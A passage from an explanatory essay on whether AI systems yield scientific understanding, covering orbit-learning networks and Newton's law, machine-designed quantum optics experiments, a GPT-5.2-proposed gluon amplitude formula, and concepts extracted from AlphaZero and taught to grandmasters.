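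The remaining task was to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance. That is an important part of Newton's achievement, but he also had to come up with the laws of motion. Lemos and colleagues argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. That seems right, but these assumptions took physicists a long time to find.

The data also had some physics built in, because the positions came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates them with a model of gravity that astronomers have fitted to observations. The half-hourly positions of the moons are therefore not direct telescope measurements, though Lemos and colleagues describe the data as real observations. The experiment shows that the method can recover a law from clean, realistic data, but it's weaker evidence about how the method would handle patchy measurements like Kepler's.

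### A predictor without a law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built much less prior knowledge into their model, a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions, to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. To represent positions as tokens, or symbols, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token.

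The network's predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. On a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.9999. When predicting a hundred steps ahead, it had a mean squared error about a thousandth of that of assuming the planet hadn't moved.

To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues then looked at how it generalised from a few examples. A physicist knows that the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies determine everything else, so given a few values of an unfamiliar quantity, they will look for a connection with those. The researchers made 100 small datasets of quantities that depended on the masses, positions and velocities in a simple way, and trained a copy of the network further on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different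 answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also trained the network further to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then repeated the exercise on thousands of simulated systems and used PySR to look for a formula behind the network's answers. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

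$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

and another was

$$F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right),$$

where $m_1$ is one of the masses and $r$ is the distance. Three of the five didn't contain the distance at all.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues used a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar cases in its training data. PySR recovered Newton's law from this program's answers for all five samples, so the formula search was working. They concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules of thumb, and that it behaves as if it used a different law for each sample.

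I would separate two parts of that conclusion, because the evidence for them isn't equally good.

There is strong evidence that no short law describes the network's forces, but weaker evidence for several different laws. This is because the same trained network produced all the answers, and each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test data. If a network's answers follow one irregular pattern, the best short formula may easily change from sample to sample.

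A second difficulty is that a planet's path didn't reveal its mass, because in the main simulations the planets didn't pull on one another and the Sun barely moved. The force on a planet, however, is proportional to its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two correct force values from every test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. The equation recovered from that network's forces was $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong.

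The researchers also tested three language models from mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, but didn't say that those ten numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the missing values were mostly poor, although Newton's law must appear many times in their training text. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and the models are now well out of date.

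### Kepler's network and Newton's network

A network could also predict these orbits without using forces. Each simulated planet moved in an exact ellipse, so the network could work out the ellipse from past positions and continue along it, as Kepler would have done.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can learn either method, depending on the training setup. They began with the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. At the start of training, this network has no information about which of its 7,000 intervals are next to each other, such as 3,000 and 3,001. It has to learn this from the data, and it had learned it only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the network's internal representation of the intervals, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. Such inaccurate distances make it hard for the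 network to learn a law that depends on distance.

One remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, although Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than intervals. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than intervals for every amount of training data they tried.

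But the network still didn't learn Newton's method until Liu and colleagues reduced how much of the past it could see. When it saw 100 past positions, they could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, with a fit of 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When it saw only two, the fit was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

It's possible to see why from the definition of acceleration. If $\vec r(t)$ is the planet's position at time $t$ and $\Delta t$ is a short interval, then

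$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

A network given two positions has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration $\vec a$, which it must compute. In these simulations every sun had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. By limiting the network to two positions, Liu and colleagues in effect specified the kind of law it should learn, much as Lemos and colleagues did by building in the second law.

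The network that used ellipses made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to 100 points averages out the noise. So if you train a network only to predict orbits and choose the most accurate version, you will tend to get Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data.

Being able to read the force from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it, a limit Vafa and colleagues had pointed out for this kind of test in general. Liu and colleagues could also find the force only because they already knew what to look for. If the law were unknown, someone would still have to search the network's activity for the right quantity and turn it into a formula.

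Tucny, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Two ways to knowledge?*, are more pessimistic. They looked at the parameters of small networks trained to solve known equations for fluids and gases. The parameters looked almost random, with no visible link to the equations. They suggest that a direct match between parameters and physics may be out of reach. Even if they are right, that doesn't rule out other kinds of explanation. Liu and colleagues found the force by combining the activity of many parts of the network, and it might not have shown up in a list of parameters either.

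### Has AI gone from laws back to prediction?

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that this is part of a wider trend in which AI has developed in the opposite direction from physics. In their account, physics began with predicting patterns, as the Maya did with Venus. Then came formulas that fitted the data, such as Kepler's laws, and finally theories based on general principles, such as Newton's and Einstein's. Early AI programs such as BACON, from the 1970s, searched for explicit formulas. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, make very accurate predictions without giving any formula.

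They give a plausible reason for this. Methods that use huge amounts of data and computing power often beat those based on human theories, so developers who want accurate predictions have little reason to look for a law. The two orbit projects fit this explanation. The graph network gave a law, but people had to design it around Newtonian mechanics. A transformer needs far less design and can learn many other kinds of sequences.

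The claim is only partly right as history, though. AI Feynman and AlphaFold 2 both appeared in 2020, and Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law two years later. Formula searches have also found new formulas as well as known ones. Vinuesa and colleagues report that sparse regression has produced entirely new, interpretable models of turbulent fluids and plasmas. Shalyt and colleagues themselves mention a formula for the concentration of dark matter, and formulas that language models have found for particle collisions.

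Shalyt and colleagues anticipate some of this, saying that the reversal isn't a universal law and that it concerns the most visible successes. But they chose which successes were most visible, and they don't count papers or results. The evidence supports a claim about where attention has gone, but it doesn't show that AI has become worse at finding laws or that researchers have stopped using it to look for them.

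Their other claim is harder to dismiss. Their table of discoveries by people and by AI gives examples of new predictions and equations from AI, but has only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks from AI, such as calculus.

### Why a short formula isn't yet a reason

A short formula is much more useful to a person than a network's parameters. Anyone who has Newton's law can see that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, which is the kind of understanding Dirac had in mind. They can also apply the law to a comet or a spacecraft, combine it with other laws, and notice when a measurement disagrees with it. Shalyt and colleagues argue that if an explicit theory fails, people can find out which part is wrong, whereas they can only retrain a black box.

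A short formula can be useless. For example, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ is shorter than Newton's law. But even when a formula is both short and accurate, people may not know why it holds. Kepler's third law was known for almost 70 years before Newton explained it. During that time, people could use it to work out that a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth would take eight years to go round, but they couldn't explain why.

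Newton's theory gives the reason in a few lines. Take a planet in a circular orbit of radius $a$ around the Sun, whose mass is $M$. To stay on the circle, the planet must accelerate towards the Sun at a rate of $4\pi^2 a/T^2$. Gravity supplies an acceleration of $GM/a^2$. Setting the two equal gives

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3,$$

which is Kepler's law with its constant explained. The constant depends on the mass of the body at the centre, so astronomers can find Jupiter's mass by timing its moons. The theory also corrects Kepler's law. The Sun moves a little as well, so $M$ should really be the mass of the Sun plus that of the planet. This makes Jupiter's year about two days shorter than it would be if Jupiter had almost no mass.

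A formula search on the planets' distances and orbital periods would be unlikely to find any of this. Mass wasn't one of the variables, and Kepler's law is so accurate that a correction of 0.05 per cent would hardly be worth the extra symbols. The search scores formulas on error and length, not on whether they explain other formulas.

Even when predictions are good, the practical benefits of science are hard to separate from understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out that the public pays for science mainly for those benefits and might be happy to get them without understanding, but it uses the result from Vafa and colleagues as a reason not to give up on understanding so quickly. Kepler's laws, for example, describe a planet that coasts around the Sun but not a spacecraft that fires its engine, while Newton's laws cover both. In MIT's *Can large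 language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa likewise says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on one task, but the difference appears when somebody needs to do another.

Newton's law can also be explained further. Newton could derive the orbits from it, but he admitted in 1713 that he hadn't been able to discover the cause of gravity. Einstein's theory gives Newton's law as an approximation for weak gravity and slow-moving bodies, which explains why the law works well for most of the planets and is slightly wrong for Mercury.

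## Quantum experiments and a gluon formula found by machine

In the orbit projects, the researchers already knew the right answer. Krenn and colleagues warn that such rediscoveries can't show whether a machine helps people understand anything new. But in quantum optics and particle physics, machines have produced results that nobody had before, and physicists have tried to turn those results into ideas they can use.

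### Designs without reasons

Two photons are entangled when measurements on them agree in ways that no separate descriptions of the photons can explain. Physicists want to produce particular entangled states, some with many photons, but often struggle to guess what equipment will produce them. In 2016 Mario Krenn, then at the University of Vienna, and his colleagues published Melvin, a program that searches for suitable experiments.

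The program has a set of virtual parts, including crystals that occasionally convert a laser photon into a pair of photons, beam splitters that reflect half the light and let the other half through, and holograms that twist a photon's wave. It connects some of these at random and calculates the state of the photons that come out, repeating this until it gets the target state. Then it removes any parts that make no difference and stores the arrangement, so that later searches can use it as a single part.

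A successful search produces a blueprint but no explanation of why it works. Anyone can confirm the result by repeating the calculation, but that doesn't show what to change for a different target. A human designer would usually combine familiar modules that each do one job. A random search isn't restricted to such modules, so its designs can be very hard to read.

### Two crystals and one pair of paths

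One of these designs produced considerably more entanglement than the physicists expected. Krenn and three colleagues worked out why and published the idea in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity".

The simplest example needs two crystals, one behind the other, with a weak laser beam passing through both. Once in a while, one of the crystals produces a pair of photons. The first crystal makes only pairs in which both photons are horizontally polarised (H), and the second makes only pairs in which both are vertically polarised (V). Neither kind of pair is entangled. Now line up the crystals so that photons from the first leave along exactly the same two paths as photons from the second. Nothing about a pair then reveals which crystal it came from. As with the two routes through a sheet of glass, quantum theory adds the arrows for the two possibilities, and the result is an entangled state:

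$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(|HH\rangle + |VV\rangle\right).$$

Placing a polarising filter at 45 degrees in each path shows the difference. A horizontal or vertical photon has an even chance of getting through. If every pair had a definite origin, the two photons would behave independently and do the same thing only half the time. In the entangled state, either both get through or neither does. If you shift one path so that it reveals which crystal made the photon, the two again do the same thing only half the time.

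The method is to provide two ways of making the photons and then remove every trace of which one happened. Zou, Wang and Mandel had already lined up photon paths from two crystals in 1991, but to study interference rather than to create entanglement. Krenn and colleagues count path identity as real understanding because physicists can apply it without any computation. Krenn helped to invent the idea, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the claim is easy to check, because anyone who has followed the example can see that a third crystal, making photons with a third property, would add a third term to the state.

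The program found an arrangement, but people did the simplifying. Physicists noticed that the arrangement was surprising and worked out the principle behind it. Krenn and colleagues say the same thing usually happened in the cases they collected from other scientists.

### Dots and lines

Experiments with more photons soon become confusing, so in 2017 Krenn, Xuemei Gu and Anton Zeilinger introduced a way to draw them. Each path is a dot, and each crystal is a line joining the two paths it sends photons into. The physicists keep only the runs in which exactly one photon arrives in every path. In those runs, the lines for the crystals that produced photons touch every dot exactly once, which mathematicians call a perfect matching.

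In an experiment with four paths, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, crystals on the lines *ab* and *cd* make horizontally polarized pairs of photons, and crystals on *ac* and *bd* make vertically polarized pairs. Only two choices of lines, *ab* with *cd* and *ac* with *bd*, touch every dot exactly once. A person can therefore tell from the graph, without simulating the equipment, that the photons are in a combination of HHHH and VVVV.

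The drawings can also show that something is impossible, which a random search can't do. Suppose the photons can have three values instead of two, called red, blue and green, and you want a state in which all the photons are red, all are blue or all are green. With four paths this works, if you add green crystals on *ad* and *bc*. With six paths it doesn't, and a short argument shows why:

- The red and blue lines must form a single ring through all six dots. If they formed separate loops, you could choose red lines from one and blue lines from another, which would add an unwanted mixture to the state.
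- Number the dots 1 to 6 around the ring. A green line can't join an odd dot to an even one, because the other four dots would then pair up along the ring and give another mixture.
- Green lines must therefore pair odd dots with odd dots. But there are three odd dots, so one is always left over.

The mathematician Ilya Bogdanov proved that larger numbers of paths fail too. The only way around this is to make the unwanted mixtures cancel each other out.

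Later programs worked directly with the drawings. Theseus, which Krenn and others published in 2021, begins with every possible line and deletes as many as it can while keeping the target state, so the program does part of the simplifying. Krenn and colleagues report that Theseus solved an open question about producing states useful for quantum computing, and that people could read off a new interference effect from the solution and use it elsewhere. They don't credit the program with understanding, because nobody had the program explain the effect in terms of quantum theory.

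Even a readable drawing covers only one case. In 2024 Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues trained a language model to write a short program that designs a whole family of experiments. The model receives the target states for the smallest few cases and has to produce code that also works for larger ones. For the state above, such a rule would be to number the paths, put horizontal crystals on 1–2, 3–4 and so on, and put vertical crystals on 2–3, 4–5 and so on, with the last one joining the final path to path 1. This rule works for any even number of photons. Like symbolic regression, the method gives people a general rule but leaves them to find out why it works. Here it works because the lines form a ring, and a ring with an even number of dots has only two perfect matchings.

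### Detectors that people only partly understand

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space. Observatories such as LIGO in the United States detect them by comparing laser light that has travelled along two arms, each four kilometres long. In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published more than 50 machine-made detector designs that, in simulations, outperform the next-generation detectors that people have planned.

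They explained how only some of the designs work. One early design took months to understand. It sends the light around an extra ring about three kilometres long before it reaches the sensor. This seems to reduce quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried.

Physicists have only blueprints for some of the designs, with no explanation of why they work. These designs could still be useful, since a detector would work just as well if nobody understood it. But an observatory costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and an explanation would help engineers judge whether a design relies on something the simulation gets wrong. It might also give them a technique to use in other instruments, as path identity did.

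### A one-line formula from 1986

Particle physicists had short formulas without reasons for them long before language models existed. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei. To predict how gluons scatter, physicists calculate an amplitude, which is like the final arrow in Feynman's *QED*. The square of its length gives the probability. They usually begin with tree diagrams, the Feynman diagrams with no closed loops. The answer depends on each gluon's helicity, which is positive or negative depending on which way the gluon spins around its direction of travel.

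In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor studied the case in which two gluons have negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity. For six gluons the expression filled many pages, and they reduced it to a single line, as *QCD Review* recounts. Stieberger and Taylor (2006), in *Multi–Gluon Scattering in Open Superstring Theory*, give the version for any number of gluons, $N$:

$$A = i\,\frac{\langle 12\rangle^4}{\langle 12\rangle\langle 23\rangle\langle 34\rangle\cdots\langle N1\rangle}.$$

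Gluons 1 and 2 are the negative ones. The bracket $\langle ij\rangle$ is a number that depends on the momenta of gluons $i$ and $j$ and shrinks to zero as their directions align. The full amplitude also includes factors for the strength of the force and the gluons' charges.

This formula meets Dirac's standard. If gluons 3 and 4 fly off in almost the same direction, $\langle 34\rangle$ is tiny, and because it is in the denominator, the amplitude is huge. Physicists can therefore see at a glance that gluons tend to come out in narrow bunches.

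They couldn't see why pages of algebra should simplify to one line. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved the formula in 1988, according to *Single-trace current correlators for 2d models of 4d gluon scattering* (2025), but the proof didn't settle that question. In 2003 Edward Witten argued that the simplicity could be understood through a kind of string theory, as *Persistent Challenges of Quantum Chromodynamics* describes. The theory uses twistor space, a different set of coordinates in which the gluons of the Parke–Taylor formula all lie on a line. Witten's work led to much faster methods of calculation. Yet in 2006, twenty years after helping to find the formula, Taylor wrote with Stieberger that the origin of its simplicity "is not clear".

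### An amplitude that should have been zero

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception to the textbook argument that the tree amplitude is zero if only one gluon has negative helicity. In that argument, each of the $n$ gluons has a polarisation vector, and every term in the calculation multiplies that vector by either another polarisation vector or a momentum. You can choose the polarisation vectors to be at right angles to one another, which makes their products zero. A nonzero term would then have to multiply each polarisation vector by a momentum, but the diagrams supply at most $n-2$ momenta, so every term is zero.

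However, choosing these vectors requires dividing by the brackets $\langle 1a\rangle$, where $a$ is any of the other gluons. If those brackets are zero, the vectors can't be chosen this way and the argument fails. Physicists had already conjectured that the amplitude might be nonzero in such a special case, according to *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026).

This doesn't happen in ordinary collisions. Guevara and colleagues work in Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space. There, all the angle brackets can be zero while each gluon still has two independent numbers, which you can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The gluons' arrows add up to zero.

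Apart from some standard factors, the amplitude depends only on which way these arrows turn. Let $s_{12}$ be $+1$ if the shorter turn from arrow 1 to arrow 2 is clockwise, and $-1$ if it is anticlockwise. A label such as $s_{2,34}$ compares arrow 2 with the sum of arrows 3 and 4. For three gluons the answer is just $s_{12}$. For four it has two terms, and for five it has eight:

$$\begin{aligned}A_{12345} = \tfrac14\big[\,& s_{51}s_{34}s_{2,34} + s_{51}s_{23}s_{23,4} - s_{51}s_{2,34}s_{23,4} + s_{45}s_{23}s_{1,23}\\ &+ s_{45}s_{12}s_{12,3} - s_{45}s_{1,23}s_{12,3} + s_{51}s_{45}s_{12,34} + s_{12}s_{34}s_{12,34}\,\big].\end{aligned}$$

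The six-gluon case has 32 terms. The physicists worked these out by hand, then got stuck. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, told the Harvard Gazette that an attempt with ChatGPT in spring 2025 had also failed (*Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, 2026).

### The formula that GPT-5.2 proposed

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes what happened next. The physicists gave the expressions to GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the company's language models. It found much shorter forms for the case in which one gluon comes in and all the others go out, spotted a pattern in them, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

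$$A_{1\cdots n} = \prod_{m=2}^{n-1} \tfrac12\left(s_{m,m+1} + s_{1,2\cdots m}\right).$$

For six gluons, this replaces 32 terms with four factors. Each factor is $+1$, $-1$ or 0, so the whole product is too.

The formula is easier to picture if we use the fact that the arrows add up to zero. We list the outgoing gluons in order and give each one the slope of its arrow. Then we cut the list after each gluon in turn and make two comparisons across the cut. The first is between the slopes of the two gluons next to the cut, and the second is between the average slopes of the groups on the left and right, with longer arrows counting for more. If the slope falls from left to right in both comparisons, the factor for that cut is $+1$. If it rises in both, the factor is $-1$. If the comparisons disagree, the factor is 0 and so is the whole amplitude.

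Suppose one gluon decays into four, whose arrows are equally wide and have slopes of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The neighbouring slopes and the average slopes both fall at every cut, so the amplitude is 1. If the slopes are 6, 1, 4 and 2, the second cut is between 1 and 4. The neighbouring slopes rise there, but the average slope falls from 3.5 before the cut to 3 after it, so the amplitude is 0. The eight-term expression gives the same two answers but takes much more work to evaluate.

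An internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof uses a method from Berends and Giele that builds the amplitude for many gluons from smaller groups. Most of the terms contain a factor that is nonzero only if the neighbours and the averages disagree at every cut. But if you multiply the change between neighbours by the change between averages at each cut, and add up the results with suitable positive weights, you get the spread of the slopes, which is positive. So the neighbours and the averages must agree at one or more cuts, and all those terms vanish. The one remaining term is nonzero only if they agree at every cut, and writing it out gives the formula.

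The physicists spent a week breaking down the solution and checking it by hand. They also confirmed that the formula behaves correctly when one gluon's energy approaches zero, which isn't obvious from the formula itself.

### What the physicists understand

The machine did the most important simplifying here, while people chose the problem, spotted the loophole and supplied the worked cases. Strominger said the team might have found a clever trick the next day, or might never have found it.

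The result is better understood than the Parke–Taylor formula was in 1988. The loophole shows why the amplitude can be nonzero, and the proof shows why so many terms disappear. The formula follows from an established theory by steps that a person can check. Kepler had no theory from which to derive his laws, so Shalyt and colleagues understate how well this formula is understood when they put amplitude formulas found by language models in the same class of discovery as his laws.

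Guevara and colleagues write that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory "remains to be understood", and they think an even simpler expression may exist. They also suggest that the amplitudes could resolve a puzzle about a simplified version of the theory. Its classical equations have many different solutions, and its tree amplitudes should contain the same information, yet physicists had thought that almost all of those amplitudes were zero.

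Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) explain in *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* that tree amplitudes generally have a smooth part and some infinitely narrow spikes, which physicists usually ignore. With one negative gluon, the smooth part is zero and only the spikes remain, so the amplitudes don't affect the rates of real collisions. But Brandhuber and colleagues point out that three-gluon amplitudes don't exist in ordinary spacetime either, and physicists use them to build all the others.

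A symmetry of gravity may provide a deeper reason for the gravitational version of the formula. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found a similar formula for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. For five gravitons, 44 terms reduce to a product of three brackets. They derived the formula from the diagrams and also from this symmetry, which generates each amplitude from the one with one fewer graviton. The second derivation assumes that the amplitude varies smoothly, and they don't know whether it works outside the special case of one particle decaying into many. Even so, this derivation came a month after the gluon paper, while Witten's account of the Parke–Taylor formula came 17 years after the formula itself.

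### Working without the machine

Path identity clearly passes this test. In 2020 experimenters in Vienna, including Krenn, used it to entangle pairs of photons in more than two dimensions. A person can also work through the six-path argument with pencil and paper.

How well people can understand the gluon formula depends on the task. Anyone who knows the rule about slopes has much of the understanding needed to use the formula. They can find the amplitude for 20 gluons by hand, since it takes only 18 factors, and they know that the rule applies only when one gluon comes in and the rest go out.

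There is less evidence that people can develop the idea further by themselves. For the graviton paper, the team gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the gravitational version, according to OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons*. Brandhuber and colleagues, who weren't part of the original team, extended the idea to a theory with more symmetry, so it had spread to other physicists. They checked every calculation, but Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, had helped with most of them. The main exception is in teaching. By August 2026, Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, had added a footnote to the standard statement that these amplitudes vanish, so students now learn where it fails.

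## Chess: teaching grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero

GPT-5.2 gave the physicists a formula they could read, but a chess program gives only a move, an estimate of who is winning and the line of play it expects. People have to work out the reason for the move themselves. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford searched the neural network of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach some of these ideas to four of the best players in the world.

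### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. A search then looks ahead along the moves the network rates highly, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and spends more time on the lines with better estimates. The program plays the move that the search rates best.

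At first the network's parameters were random, so AlphaZero played almost at random against itself. But a search that looks a few moves ahead does slightly better than the network alone, because some of the sequences of moves it examines end in checkmate. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

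In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 155 games and lost 6 in a thousand-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, far more than a person can, but Stockfish examined about 60 million. The difference suggests that much of AlphaZero's strength lies in its neural network's judgement, which people might be able to learn from.

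### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

Learning from AlphaZero would be very hard if its network represented chess in a completely foreign way. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for familiar concepts in the network. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was a co-author.

The network processes a position in a series of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. Conventional chess programs contain formulas for many human concepts, such as how safe a king is or whether a pawn has a path to the far end that no enemy pawn can block. McGrath and colleagues used these formulas to score a large set of positions. For each concept, they then trained a probe, a weighted sum of activations, to reproduce the scores. If the probe works on new positions, the activations contain information about the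 concept in an easily readable form.

Many of the probes worked, often better than probes that used the board itself, so the network must have been computing something close to the human concept. McGrath and colleagues also tracked which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of the result. Early in training, the best predictor was mostly material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important much later. According to the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many concepts became readable around the time the program's opening play was changing fastest.

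McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe shows only a correlation, not that the network uses the concept to choose its moves. The same problem applied to the forces that Liu and colleagues read from their orbit network. A probe also finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network and identified human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy from the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from the deeper ones, which contribute more to the quality of play. If half the test positions contain a concept, guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The layers most useful for a player to learn from may also be the hardest to describe in ordinary chess terms.

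### Finding an idea without knowing what it is

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts without naming them first. They had posted an earlier version in 2023 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Their co-author Demis Hassabis had compared learning from an AI to having Kasparov explain a move.

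The researchers represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find the weights, they compare lines of play. AlphaZero's search produces the line it prefers and also many lines that it judged to be worse. If the program prefers a line because of some concept, positions in that line should score higher for the concept than positions in the worse line. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the better line, $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of the worse one, and $v$ the list of weights. The computer then looks for

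$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \le T.$$

The quantity being minimised is the sum of the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple. (Some minimum margin is also necessary, since otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy the conditions.)

Suppose a layer had only two activations. In the better line they are (3, 1) after one move and (4, 0) after two, and in the worse line they are (1, 2) and (2, 2). The weights (1, 0) give the better line scores of 3 and 4 and the worse line scores of 1 and 2, so they satisfy both conditions. The weights (0, 1) fail because they score the better line lower. The real layers have thousands of activations, so a single pair of lines would leave too many possible sets of weights. Schut and colleagues therefore compare the best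 line with several worse ones, including some that branch off after a move or two. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reverse the inequality.

The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent of the points against the weaker. A concept that distinguishes the two is unlikely to be common knowledge among club players.

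### Which concepts are worth teaching?

Most of the directions found this way are useless to a student. Some describe only a single position, and others describe things people already know. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove both kinds.

The first tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected example positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher along the same direction than a worse line at every step. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

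Any student might improve by imitating a stronger player, so for comparison the researchers trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy that studied the concept did much better on new examples of it. It also improved on random positions, so the concepts seem to be useful for chess in general. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

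The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of directions from each set. They counted a concept as new if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave a closer match than those from the human games. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

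An idea can count as "new" here even if grandmasters understand it well, because an idea they rarely get to play would still be missing from the human games. The comparison also uses AlphaZero's network, which was trained far more on the kinds of positions that arise in AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, and say that a new concept may combine familiar ones in an unfamiliar setting.

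### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human trial. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly divided between the first and third phases, and nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

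| Player | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, but by very different amounts. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before the lesson and in nearly half after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

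### A bishop that takes two moves instead of one

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose the square e3, which brings the bishop into play and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead. Black attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

This loses no time, although it seems to, because Black has used a move too. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is now on h6 and no longer helps protect the square where Black's king will shelter.

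The difference becomes important five moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles and then attacks White's queen, which White gives up for a knight and a bishop. Players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop at six together, so the exchange looks bad. White also has no immediate follow-up and carries on bringing out pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in this position because the pawn on h6 has weakened the defences of Black's king. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

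That is a good short explanation of the move because it includes both a reason and what would have to change for the move to be wrong. But it explains only this position, and Schut and colleagues wrote it themselves after studying AlphaZero's line.

The second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn from in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this one too. After seeing the answer, they called the queen move useful because it stops a black knight from reaching a good square, defends a pawn and prepares the pawn offer, which they called "not natural". Elsewhere the players described AlphaZero's ideas as clever, very interesting or new, and some positions as very complicated.

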